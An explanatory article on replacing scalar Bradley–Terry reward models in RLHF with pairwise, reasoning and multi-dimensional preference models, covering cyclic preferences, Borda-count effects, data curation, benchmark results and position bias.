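# General preference models and multi-dimensional reward models as replacements for a scalar reward

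## What a scalar reward model is and what it assumes

A scalar reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and one response and outputs one number estimating how much people would like the response. Language model developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a model that can already follow instructions learns which of its answers people prefer. Because each response gets one number, all the responses to a prompt fall into a single order from best to worst. Proposed replacements that drop this restriction include models that read two responses side by side, models that turn each response into a vector, hybrids that add a term for circular preferences to a ranking score, and models that score qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately. All of them depart from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published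 in 1952.

### From comparisons to a number

People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so data collection usually starts from comparisons. A labeler sees a prompt and two responses and marks which is better, often on a scale of five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers often reduce these ratings to a binary label before training. Each training example then consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The chosen response may itself be wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

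*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected human preferences for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. Because labelers must put all the responses in one list, they cannot report that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

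To build the reward model, the developer takes a language model, removes the final layer that predicts the next word, and puts in its place a small linear layer that maps the network's internal state at the end of the response to one number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. Training then needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. Bradley and Terry supposed that every item has a positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of the two strengths added together. With each strength written as $e^{r}$, this becomes

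$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeler's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

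The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. When they trained reward models on four fifths of the labelers at a time, the models correctly predicted 72.4% of those labelers' choices and 69.6% of the other labelers' choices. Two labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so a scalar reward predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler's choices would.

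### How the number steers a language model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the language model. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol π. The usual objective is

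$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own responses, so it grows as the policy moves further from the reference. The coefficient β sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will produce text that scores well but reads badly.

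This objective has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. A response that scores one point above another gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ in relative probability, about 7.4 when β is 0.5. The size of the gaps therefore matters here, whereas best-of-n selection uses only the order. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, solves this equation for r and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. It makes the same assumption about preferences.

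Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older algorithms train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on a prompt. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average of a group: the policy writes G responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and response i receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

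A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in the response, and a negative one lowers it. Four responses with rewards 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. DeepSeek drew 64 responses per question and set the KL coefficient to 0.04. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, notes that the KL term goes directly into the loss, not the reward. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero, and the version of the algorithm in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant to keep the division stable. The advantages are then all zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group's rewards.

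### What a difference of two numbers implies

To see what Bradley–Terry rules out, it helps to have a quantity that assumes less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, define the preference score of A over B as the log-odds that people prefer A:

$$s(A \succ B \mid x) = \log \frac{P(A \succ B \mid x)}{1 - P(A \succ B \mid x)}.$$

The score is positive when A is the favorite and zero when the two are evenly matched, and it changes sign when A and B trade places. Any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 has such scores, however tangled the preferences are. Under Bradley–Terry the odds of A over B are $e^{r(A)}/e^{r(B)}$, and taking the logarithm leaves

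$$s(A \succ B) = r(A) - r(B).$$

Transitivity follows at once. If the score of A over B is positive, then r(A) > r(B); if the score of B over C is positive, then r(B) > r(C); hence r(A) > r(C), and A must be the favorite over C. But the formula also fixes by how much, since r(A) − r(C) is the sum of r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C):

$$s(A \succ C) = s(A \succ B) + s(B \succ C).$$

A Bradley–Terry model assumes that differences in reward are additive. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model must predict that they choose A over C 88% of the time, regardless of how often they actually do.

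Conversely, if log-odds are additive, a scalar reward can reproduce them. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) builds on an earlier result for comparisons with numerical margins. If the margins around every loop of three items sum to zero, then one number per item reproduces them all. The same algebra works for log-odds. Let R be any fixed response, and let r(Y) = s(Y ≻ R). Additivity then gives s(Y ≻ Z) = s(Y ≻ R) + s(R ≻ Z) = r(Y) − r(Z). Additivity is therefore equivalent to the Bradley–Terry assumption, and transitivity is a weaker consequence of it.

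Mixing a ranking with a loop, as Singh and Davidov do in one of their examples, can produce preferences that are transitive but far from additive. Suppose A over B scores 2, B over C scores 2, and A over C scores only 1. These preferences are transitive, in the order A, B, C, but additivity would require a score of 4 for A over C. The scores mean that people choose A over B and B over C 88% of the time each, and A over C 73% of the time. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when neighbors in the ranking are one point apart, which predicts 73%, 73% and 88%. The model therefore gets the order right but misestimates all three strengths. This error would not affect best-of-n selection, but it would affect a policy trained with the KL objective, because the score gaps appear in the exponent of the policy's probabilities.

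### Three responses in a loop

A small example shows the more drastic failure. Three responses to the same prompt have scores from 1 to 3 on three attributes:

| Response | Correct | Clear | Safe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose a labeler compares responses on correctness, safety and clarity, and prefers whichever is better on most of them. The labeler prefers A to B because A is more correct and safer, B to C because B is more correct and clearer, and C to A because C is clearer and safer. These preferences are cyclic, or intransitive. No scalar reward r can reproduce them, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is a contradiction.

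Suppose labelers are noisy, and the majority winner gets 73% of the votes in each pair. Each of the three preference scores is then 1, so they sum to 3 around the loop, where additivity requires 0. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. This is because the three reward gaps around the loop always sum to zero, so widening one in the right direction must push another in the wrong direction, and since the loss is convex, it is lowest when all the gaps are zero. A strict ranking can get at most two of the three pairs right. For example, the order A, B, C is right about A against B and B against C, but wrong about C against A.

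Best-of-3 selection would then return whichever response scored highest because of noise in the reward model's training. GRPO makes this problem somewhat worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns small differences caused by noise into a full-strength training signal. A group with exactly equal rewards contributes no reward signal, but rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as rewards of 10, 0 and −10, unless the stabilizing constant is large enough to matter.

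The loop depends on the labeler's rule as well as the table. A labeler who adds up the attribute scores would call the same three responses a tie. One who adds them with unequal weights would break the tie, but would always end up with a ranking rather than a loop.

### What one number can lose

Of the preference patterns that a scalar reward can't represent, cycles have drawn the most mathematical attention. Raheja and Pochhi trace them to different attributes dominating different comparisons, as in the example. How often people's preferences between real responses form cycles is an empirical question.

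The separate attributes behind a judgment are also lost in a single number, even when preferences are transitive. A fourth response with scores of (2, 2, 2) would have the same sum as A, though A is more correct and much harder to read. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A developer can't reweight a scalar reward to match such a change, because it no longer contains the separate scores, and has to collect new labels or train a new model. Lambert describes preference modeling as, at best, a compression of many dimensions of reward into one.

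Labelers also differ significantly from one another, even when they understand the task in a similar way and try to be consistent, according to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper. If a reward model predicts a 73% probability that A is preferred to B, the reward gap is 1 whether every labeler leans mildly toward A or 73% of them always choose A and the rest always choose B.

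Disagreement between people can even produce a cycle that no individual holds. If the columns of the table represent three people instead of three attributes, one ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two out of three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A more flexible pairwise model could represent this cycle, but it would not show whose preferences produced it. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of labelers, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Some of the information that a scalar reward loses is therefore already missing from pairwise data.

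### What a replacement has to do

Any replacement must first be able to represent the preference information that a scalar reward loses. For a preference cycle, it must be able to assign a score of 1 to each of the comparisons A over B, B over C, and C over A.

A reward model must also take little compute to run. A scalar reward model evaluates K responses in K passes, whereas a model that reads two responses together needs a pass for every pair to capture all the preferences among them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a conflict between expressiveness and efficiency. For a group of 64 responses, the size DeepSeek used, a scalar model needs 64 passes and a pairwise model needs 2,016, or 4,032 if the developer runs each pair in both orders to cancel out any effect of position.

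A richer model must also provide a training signal for the policy. The KL objective and GRPO's formula both take one number per response, so they cannot use a table of pairwise scores directly. In the three-response example, there is no best response to move the policy toward. Anyone who adopts a richer model must therefore either convert its output into one number per response or give the policy a goal other than maximizing reward.

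## The case for keeping a single score

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning can use a scalar reward model's output directly. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes a different kind of reward but still describes scalar models as the standard reward interface in RLHF. One can defend scalar models without believing that human preferences are one-dimensional. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, with the reward representing whatever labelers paid attention to in the responses they saw.

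### What a single score makes easy

Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), and at any size the model processes each response once. After scoring 64 responses, a developer needs one more pass to rank a 65th, but may need 64 with a joint-input preference model. Reward models have less of a compute advantage over preference embeddings. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the compute for embeddings also grows in proportion to the number of responses, not its square.

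A list of scores also has a maximum, so a developer can always identify a best response and train a policy to produce it. If two responses tie for the highest score, either can be the target.

Scalar models also cope well with sparse data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with public chatbot rankings, where 130 chatbots met in 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modeling, each response typically appears in one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for every response, so the network has to compute scores from features that many responses share. The paper proves that if a true reward exists and varies smoothly with those features, a Bradley–Terry network's estimates converge to it, up to an additive constant. A dataset with one comparison per response also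 contains no preference cycles, so a richer model could learn a cycle from it only by generalizing across different responses.

### Why the right order may be enough

As the example of transitive but non-additive preferences showed, a Bradley–Terry fit can get the order right and the probabilities wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that for optimization the order is what counts. If r is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, they ask only that for any two responses

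$$\big(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B)\big)\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) > 0.$$

They call this order consistency. It makes $\hat r$ an increasing function of r, and best-of-n selection then returns the same response under both.

Developers observe only labels, never r. Sun and colleagues assume that a labeler picks the truly better response with a probability that starts at 50% or more and rises with the gap in true reward. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's older model, which uses a Gaussian curve, both fit this assumption. If it holds, the majority is right about every pair, so a model that matches the labels as well as possible also tends to recover the true order. However, the formal guarantee of the right order on 90% of pairs applies only to a model that agrees with more than 99.9% of the labels. The InstructGPT reward models agreed with about 72%.

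A scalar reward can work well without the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and they used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They trained both kinds of model on simulated labels for six language models and two datasets, then used each to select the best of 500 responses. With 40,000 comparisons and fairly noisy labels, selecting with the classifiers generally produced better responses. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

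Whether the order of the scores is enough depends on how the developer uses them. Doubling every reward preserves the order but has the same effect on the KL objective as halving β. GRPO cancels out doubling, but not changes in the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the middle response an advantage of 0, while rewards of 0, 1 and 10, in the same order, give it −0.59, so the policy learns to avoid it. Without a KL penalty, the gaps don't affect the final result because, as Raheja and Pochhi note, the best policy then always gives the top-scoring response. That policy doesn't account for people who would have preferred a different response.

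The argument's first assumption fails when preferences are cyclic, because there is then no true reward whose order a model could recover. The experiments could not reveal this problem, because the simulated labels came from another reward model that gave each response a single score.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit does to a cycle

The earlier cycle among three people, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 each, shows how much accuracy the fit gives up. Let d be the reward gap between the majority's choice and the other response in one of these pairs. The expected loss on the pair is

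$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{3}\log\sigma(-d) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)\big] - \tfrac{d}{6}.$$

The bracket, with its factor of one half, is the loss that a pair would have if people chose by tossing a coin. Only the last term, −d/6, reflects what the majority wants, and because the gaps around a loop sum to zero, the three last terms cancel. The model therefore gives all three responses equal rewards, as before, and predicts 0.5 for every pair, with an average loss of log 2, or 0.693. A model free to predict 2/3 for each pair would reach

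$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{1}{3} = 0.637.$$

More data of the same kind will not help, because when the rewards are equal, A's wins over B push A's reward up as much as its losses to C push it down. Random labeling errors do less harm. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels contradicted the true reward, which is about the same as the share of votes that go against the majority here. The models still followed the scaling trend they had shown with clean labels, though a little less closely.

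Huang and colleagues apply a general theorem that splits preference scores into two parts, a difference in scalar rewards and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every response. The three-way cycle has only the cyclic part, so a scalar reward cannot represent any of it.

A defender can reply that a tie is a reasonable summary of the group, even though it predicts any single comparison poorly. Each of the three people has a different favorite, and the situation is symmetric. Equal rewards also do no harm under the KL objective. If the reference model writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, the optimal policy keeps those proportions.

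### Ranking by average wins

The tie is a special case of a result about mixed judgments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that influences the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity. It proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their places on each ballot.

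The reason lies in the loss. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{Y \neq A} \sigma\big(r(A) - r(Y)\big) = \sum_{Y \neq A} P(A \succ Y).$$

Fitting a scalar reward matches each response's predicted average win rate to its actual one, so a response that wins more often gets a higher reward. This result assumes unlimited data, a model that can assign any rewards, and equally frequent comparisons of all pairs. Real datasets compare some pairs more often than others, so a response can also gain from being compared with weak responses.

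Borda count can contradict the majority's ranking even when there is no cycle. Suppose three of five labelers rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore places B about 0.31 above A and predicts that 58% of labelers will choose B over A, when only 40% do. A scalar reward could represent the majority's order of A, B, C, but a different order gives a lower training loss. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among Borda count's known failures that it can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head.

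Some would still choose B, because nobody ranks it last, whereas two in five labelers rank A last. Borda count also limits the influence of strong feelings, because each labeler adds to a response's score only the share of responses they consider worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that when labelers differ only by random noise with the same distribution for every response, the Borda ranking generally agrees with the ranking by average benefit.

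Their main counterexample is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 20 units. The average benefit is 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the grant out, so the reward model learns to omit it. Labelers can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. In the five-person example, the three who favor A can claim to rank B last, which lowers B's average to 40% and puts A first.

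Not all of these objections favor a richer pairwise model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data, because the choices don't record how much anyone cares. A model that can represent cycles would also miss the low-income students if it learned from the same comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effects of this compromise with real labels. They used an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half harmlessness, and tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time. One trained on the harmlessness half did so 3.7% of the time but judged helpfulness no better than chance. The model trained on both preferred the harmful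 answer 25.1% of the time and judged helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy. The researchers then trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, and reduced each distribution to a single number by taking a pessimistic value near the bottom. Ranking responses by that number lowered the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

### How far better data has taken scalar models

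Defenders can also argue that scalar models have done badly because of their training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this at Skywork AI in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, selected or relabeled 26 million of them, and trained eight scalar models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

The curation had two stages. In the first, human annotators checked labels under a strict protocol, using search engines to verify factual claims and running code to test programming answers. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models labeled these, with human-checked examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no human labor. The best reward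 model from the first stage screened the remaining data, and language models re-judged the pairs whose labels did not match its predictions. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, filtered the data further.

| Scalar reward model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, hard cases | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8B | 69.1 | 49.3 | 62.9 |
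| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70B | 73.8 | 54.0 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 75.2 | 59.7 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 8B | 88.6 | 93.5 | 83.4 |

RM-Bench tests whether a model can judge substance when style is misleading, and JudgeBench contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues also trained the last model in the table on discarded pairs, after swapping the labels.

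The most useful comparison is between two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters, v0.2 and V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Both start from the same Llama model and output one number, but the older one had only 80,000 training pairs, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The newer one averages 16.7 points more. Quantity alone does not explain the gain. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs, the model did no better than the starting model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Human checking raised the average from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 74.2 under the full protocol.

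Changing the loss helped less. Among the models built on Gemma-2-27B that Liu and colleagues tested, the original Skywork model had the best average score, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. They caution that this result covers one family of models.

Scalar models are still used and competitive in 2026. *CodeScaler* (2026) trains one with the same loss to score computer programs. In the RM-Bench comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the strongest Skywork-Reward-V2 model still leads, with an average of 96.0. It also scores 86.5 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with new human-written prompts. Malik (2026) reports in *RewardBench 2* that results on the benchmark correlate highly with performance in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. On JudgeBench, however, the Skywork model scored 83.4, behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 86.2 at its highest effort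 setting.

These results strongly support working on the data before redesigning the reward model's output. They provide much less evidence about cyclic preferences, because the benchmarks label responses as better or worse in advance and don't test whether a model can reproduce a cycle among three responses. A richer model might also gain from the same 26 million pairs, so a fair comparison would have to train both kinds of model on them.

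## The case for models that read both responses together

A joint-input preference model reads the prompt and two responses in a single pass and outputs the probability that one is better than the other. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent preferences that don't fit any ranking. It may also pick up differences between similar responses that separate readings miss. However, its output can depend on which response comes first, a weakness that scalar models don't share.

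### How joint reading works

The developer joins the prompt, response A and response B into one sequence, with markers between them, and feeds it to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer's attention layers update each token's internal representation with information from other tokens. If A answers 42 and B answers 126, the representation of "126" can reflect the disagreement. A scalar model processes A and B in separate passes, leaving only their final scores to compare.

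In an encoder, a transformer built for analyzing text, every token can attend to every other. In the decoders that chatbots use, a token can attend only to earlier ones, so the model can use the first response when processing the second, but not the second when processing the first. The model's judgment comes at the end and can use both.

There are two common ways to get a probability out of the network. One is to add a small classification layer that outputs a number z, with P(A ≻ B) = σ(z). The other is to ask in the prompt which response is better and look at the probabilities of the next token being "1" or "2". Other tokens also get some probability, so the developer rescales:

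$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{p(\text{"1"})}{p(\text{"1"}) + p(\text{"2"})} = \sigma(z_1 - z_2),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the raw scores that the network gives the two tokens. The preference score is then $z_1 - z_2$.

### Why it can represent any preference

The model gives each pair of responses a preference score, g(A, B). A scalar reward is the special case g(A, B) = r(A) − r(B), which forces the scores around a loop of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, to sum to zero. Without that restriction, g(A, B), g(B, C) and g(C, A) can all equal 1.

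Training can find these values if the preferences are in the data. If a share p of people choose A over B, the expected loss on that pair is lowest when the model predicts p. A joint-input model with enough data and capacity can reach this minimum on every pair at once, even when the preferences form a cycle.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that joint-input models have another advantage, because their best prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other responses are in the dataset. In the earlier example with five labelers, a Bradley–Terry model trained only on A and B puts A ahead by 0.41, since A wins 60% of the time. Adding C to the data puts B ahead by 0.31, although the labelers' preferences between A and B haven't changed. The ideal joint-input model predicts 60% for A in both cases. A developer who collects new responses after each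 round of policy training could therefore extend the existing preference model, but would need to relearn a reward model. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with finite data a learned preference model may still depend on which responses it was trained on.

### From PairRM to general-purpose language models

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, wanted to pick the best of the answers from 11 open language models. They argued that good models' answers may differ by only a few words, and that even people find it hard to rate such answers without comparing them directly. Their ranker, PairRanker (later known as PairRM), is an encoder with 400 million parameters. Its input has a marker before the prompt and before each response, and the network's representation of each marker serves as a summary of the text that follows. A small output layer scores each response by combining its summary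 with the prompt's, and the difference between the two scores is the strength of the preference.

This resembles a scalar model, but attention mixes the two responses before the model scores them. A's score against B can therefore differ from its score against C, which makes cyclic preferences possible.

Jiang and colleagues trained PairRM on labels from BARTScore, an automatic measure of how well a response matches a reference answer, rather than on human judgments. PairRM's rankings had a correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's, compared with 0.41 for the best ranker that scored responses separately. This supports reading both responses together, but not conclusively, because the rival rankers used different training losses and ChatGPT's rankings came from pairwise comparisons, which may have favored a pairwise ranker.

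Developers later built preference models from general-purpose language models. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a model that can already answer a question such as "which answer do you prefer?" and fine-tuning it on human comparisons. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), Dong and colleagues did this with LLaMA-3-8B. They turned each comparison into an instruction with a one-token answer, so they could train the model on preferences with the ordinary next-token loss.

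A model that reads both responses can still judge worse than a scalar model. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested a pair model built on Llama-3-8B, and it selected correct solutions to math problems less often than three scalar models did. Their own model also reads both solutions, but it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Models that reason before judging

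PairJudge RM checks two solutions to a math problem step by step and labels each one correct or incorrect. It can give both the same label, so its output is not strictly a preference.

To build the training set, Liu, Yao and colleagues started with about 860,000 problems and removed multiple-choice questions, proofs and badly formatted items, which left 426,000. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 24 solutions to each. For problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then judged pairs of solutions and wrote out its reasoning. Of its 2.2 million judgments, 1.3 million were right about both solutions, and 432,000 of those also followed the required format closely enough to keep. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate those 432,000 judgments.

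The PairJudge RM paper includes a controlled test that used the same questions and the same compute to train a smaller-scale version of PairJudge RM and a critic that reasons about one solution at a time. The pair model judged correctness more accurately than the critic, at 70.4% against 67.7% on the MATH benchmark and 64.2% against 56.9% on harder Olympiad problems. Some of this gain may come from the test's design. Every pair contained two different final answers, so at most one could be correct, and only the pair model could use that clue. An example in the paper shows a more general weakness of reading solutions separately. The critic gave two nearly identical correct solutions probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.9999 of being correct, while PairJudge RM marked both as correct.

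*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guo, Chi and colleagues, avoids the need for a teacher whose reasoning is good enough to imitate. Its model, RRM, compares two responses in a long chain of thought and must pick a winner. It learns by GRPO with a reward of +1 for picking the right response and −1 otherwise, so training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct verdicts.

The dataset had about 420,000 pairs. About 80,000 came from the Skywork-Reward collection and 80,000 from Tülu 3, an open training project. GPT-4o labeled 80,000 more, and the remaining 180,000 each paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, on questions whose answers a program could check. Guo, Chi and colleagues also trained DirectJudge on the same data and base models, but it gives its verdict without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of labeled pairs, and agreement with human labels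 on PandaLM Test.

| Model | Chat | Chat, hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench overall | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 70.3 |
| RRM-7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 | 72.9 |
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| RRM-32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 | 78.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (scalar) | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 76.6 |

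Written reasoning mostly helps with mathematics and code, which make up the reasoning category. Elsewhere the results are mixed. The 32B model loses four points on hard chat questions, and the 7B model loses almost five on safety. The scalar model still has the best overall RewardBench score. However, RRM-32B picked the correct answer 80.7% of the time when shown a correct and an incorrect answer to difficult questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, while an earlier version of the scalar model did so 48.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

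The advantage may not carry over to matters of taste. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report that RRM-7B agreed with 44.7% of the labels on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 53.1% for an 8-billion-parameter scalar Skywork model. Their own system, Rubric-ARM, scored 63.2%. It uses two models based on Qwen3-8B: one reads the prompt and writes a list of criteria, and the other reads both responses and checks them against the list before choosing.

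The criteria writer and the judge first learn from examples, then alternate in reinforcement learning. While the criteria writer stays fixed, the judge earns one reward for matching the dataset's preference label and another for following the required format. Then the judge stays fixed, and the criteria writer earns a reward whenever its list leads the judge to the right verdict. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. The word "war" misled RRM-7B, which never reached a decision. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the response to address thumb wars, and the judge correctly rejected a response about armed conflict.

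### When the verdict depends on the order

If 70% of people prefer A to B, then 30% prefer B to A, regardless of which response they see first. Munos and colleagues assume that a preference model respects this. A scalar model always does, because r(A) − r(B) changes sign when A and B are swapped. A joint-input model treats "A then B" and "B then A" as different inputs, and nothing in the network forces g(B, A) to equal −g(A, B). Three responses form three pairs, but the network produces six outputs, one for each ordering. The flexibility that lets it represent cycles also lets its two outputs for the same pair contradict each other.

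Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second. It chooses whichever response comes first. The log-odds in favor of A are

$$\log\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 0.847 \quad\text{and}\quad \log\frac{0.45}{0.55} = -0.201.$$

These can be split into a preference score s, which belongs to the responses, and a position effect b, which helps the one in first place. The first value is s + b and the second is s − b, so

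$$s = \frac{0.847 - 0.201}{2} = 0.323, \qquad b = \frac{0.847 + 0.201}{2} = 0.524.$$

The symmetrized probability that A is better is σ(0.323), or about 0.58. The same calculation for B gives 0.42, so the two probabilities now sum to one.

The verdict flips whenever b is larger than s in absolute size, so a moderate position effect changes the verdict only when the two responses are close in quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that position bias is most pronounced when the responses differ little in quality. Joint reading is supposed to be most useful for these same comparisons.

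*AesRM* (2026), a study of reward models for video, found that swapping the order of the two inputs reversed the preference of UniRM, an existing pairwise model, on 29.9% of the pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another.

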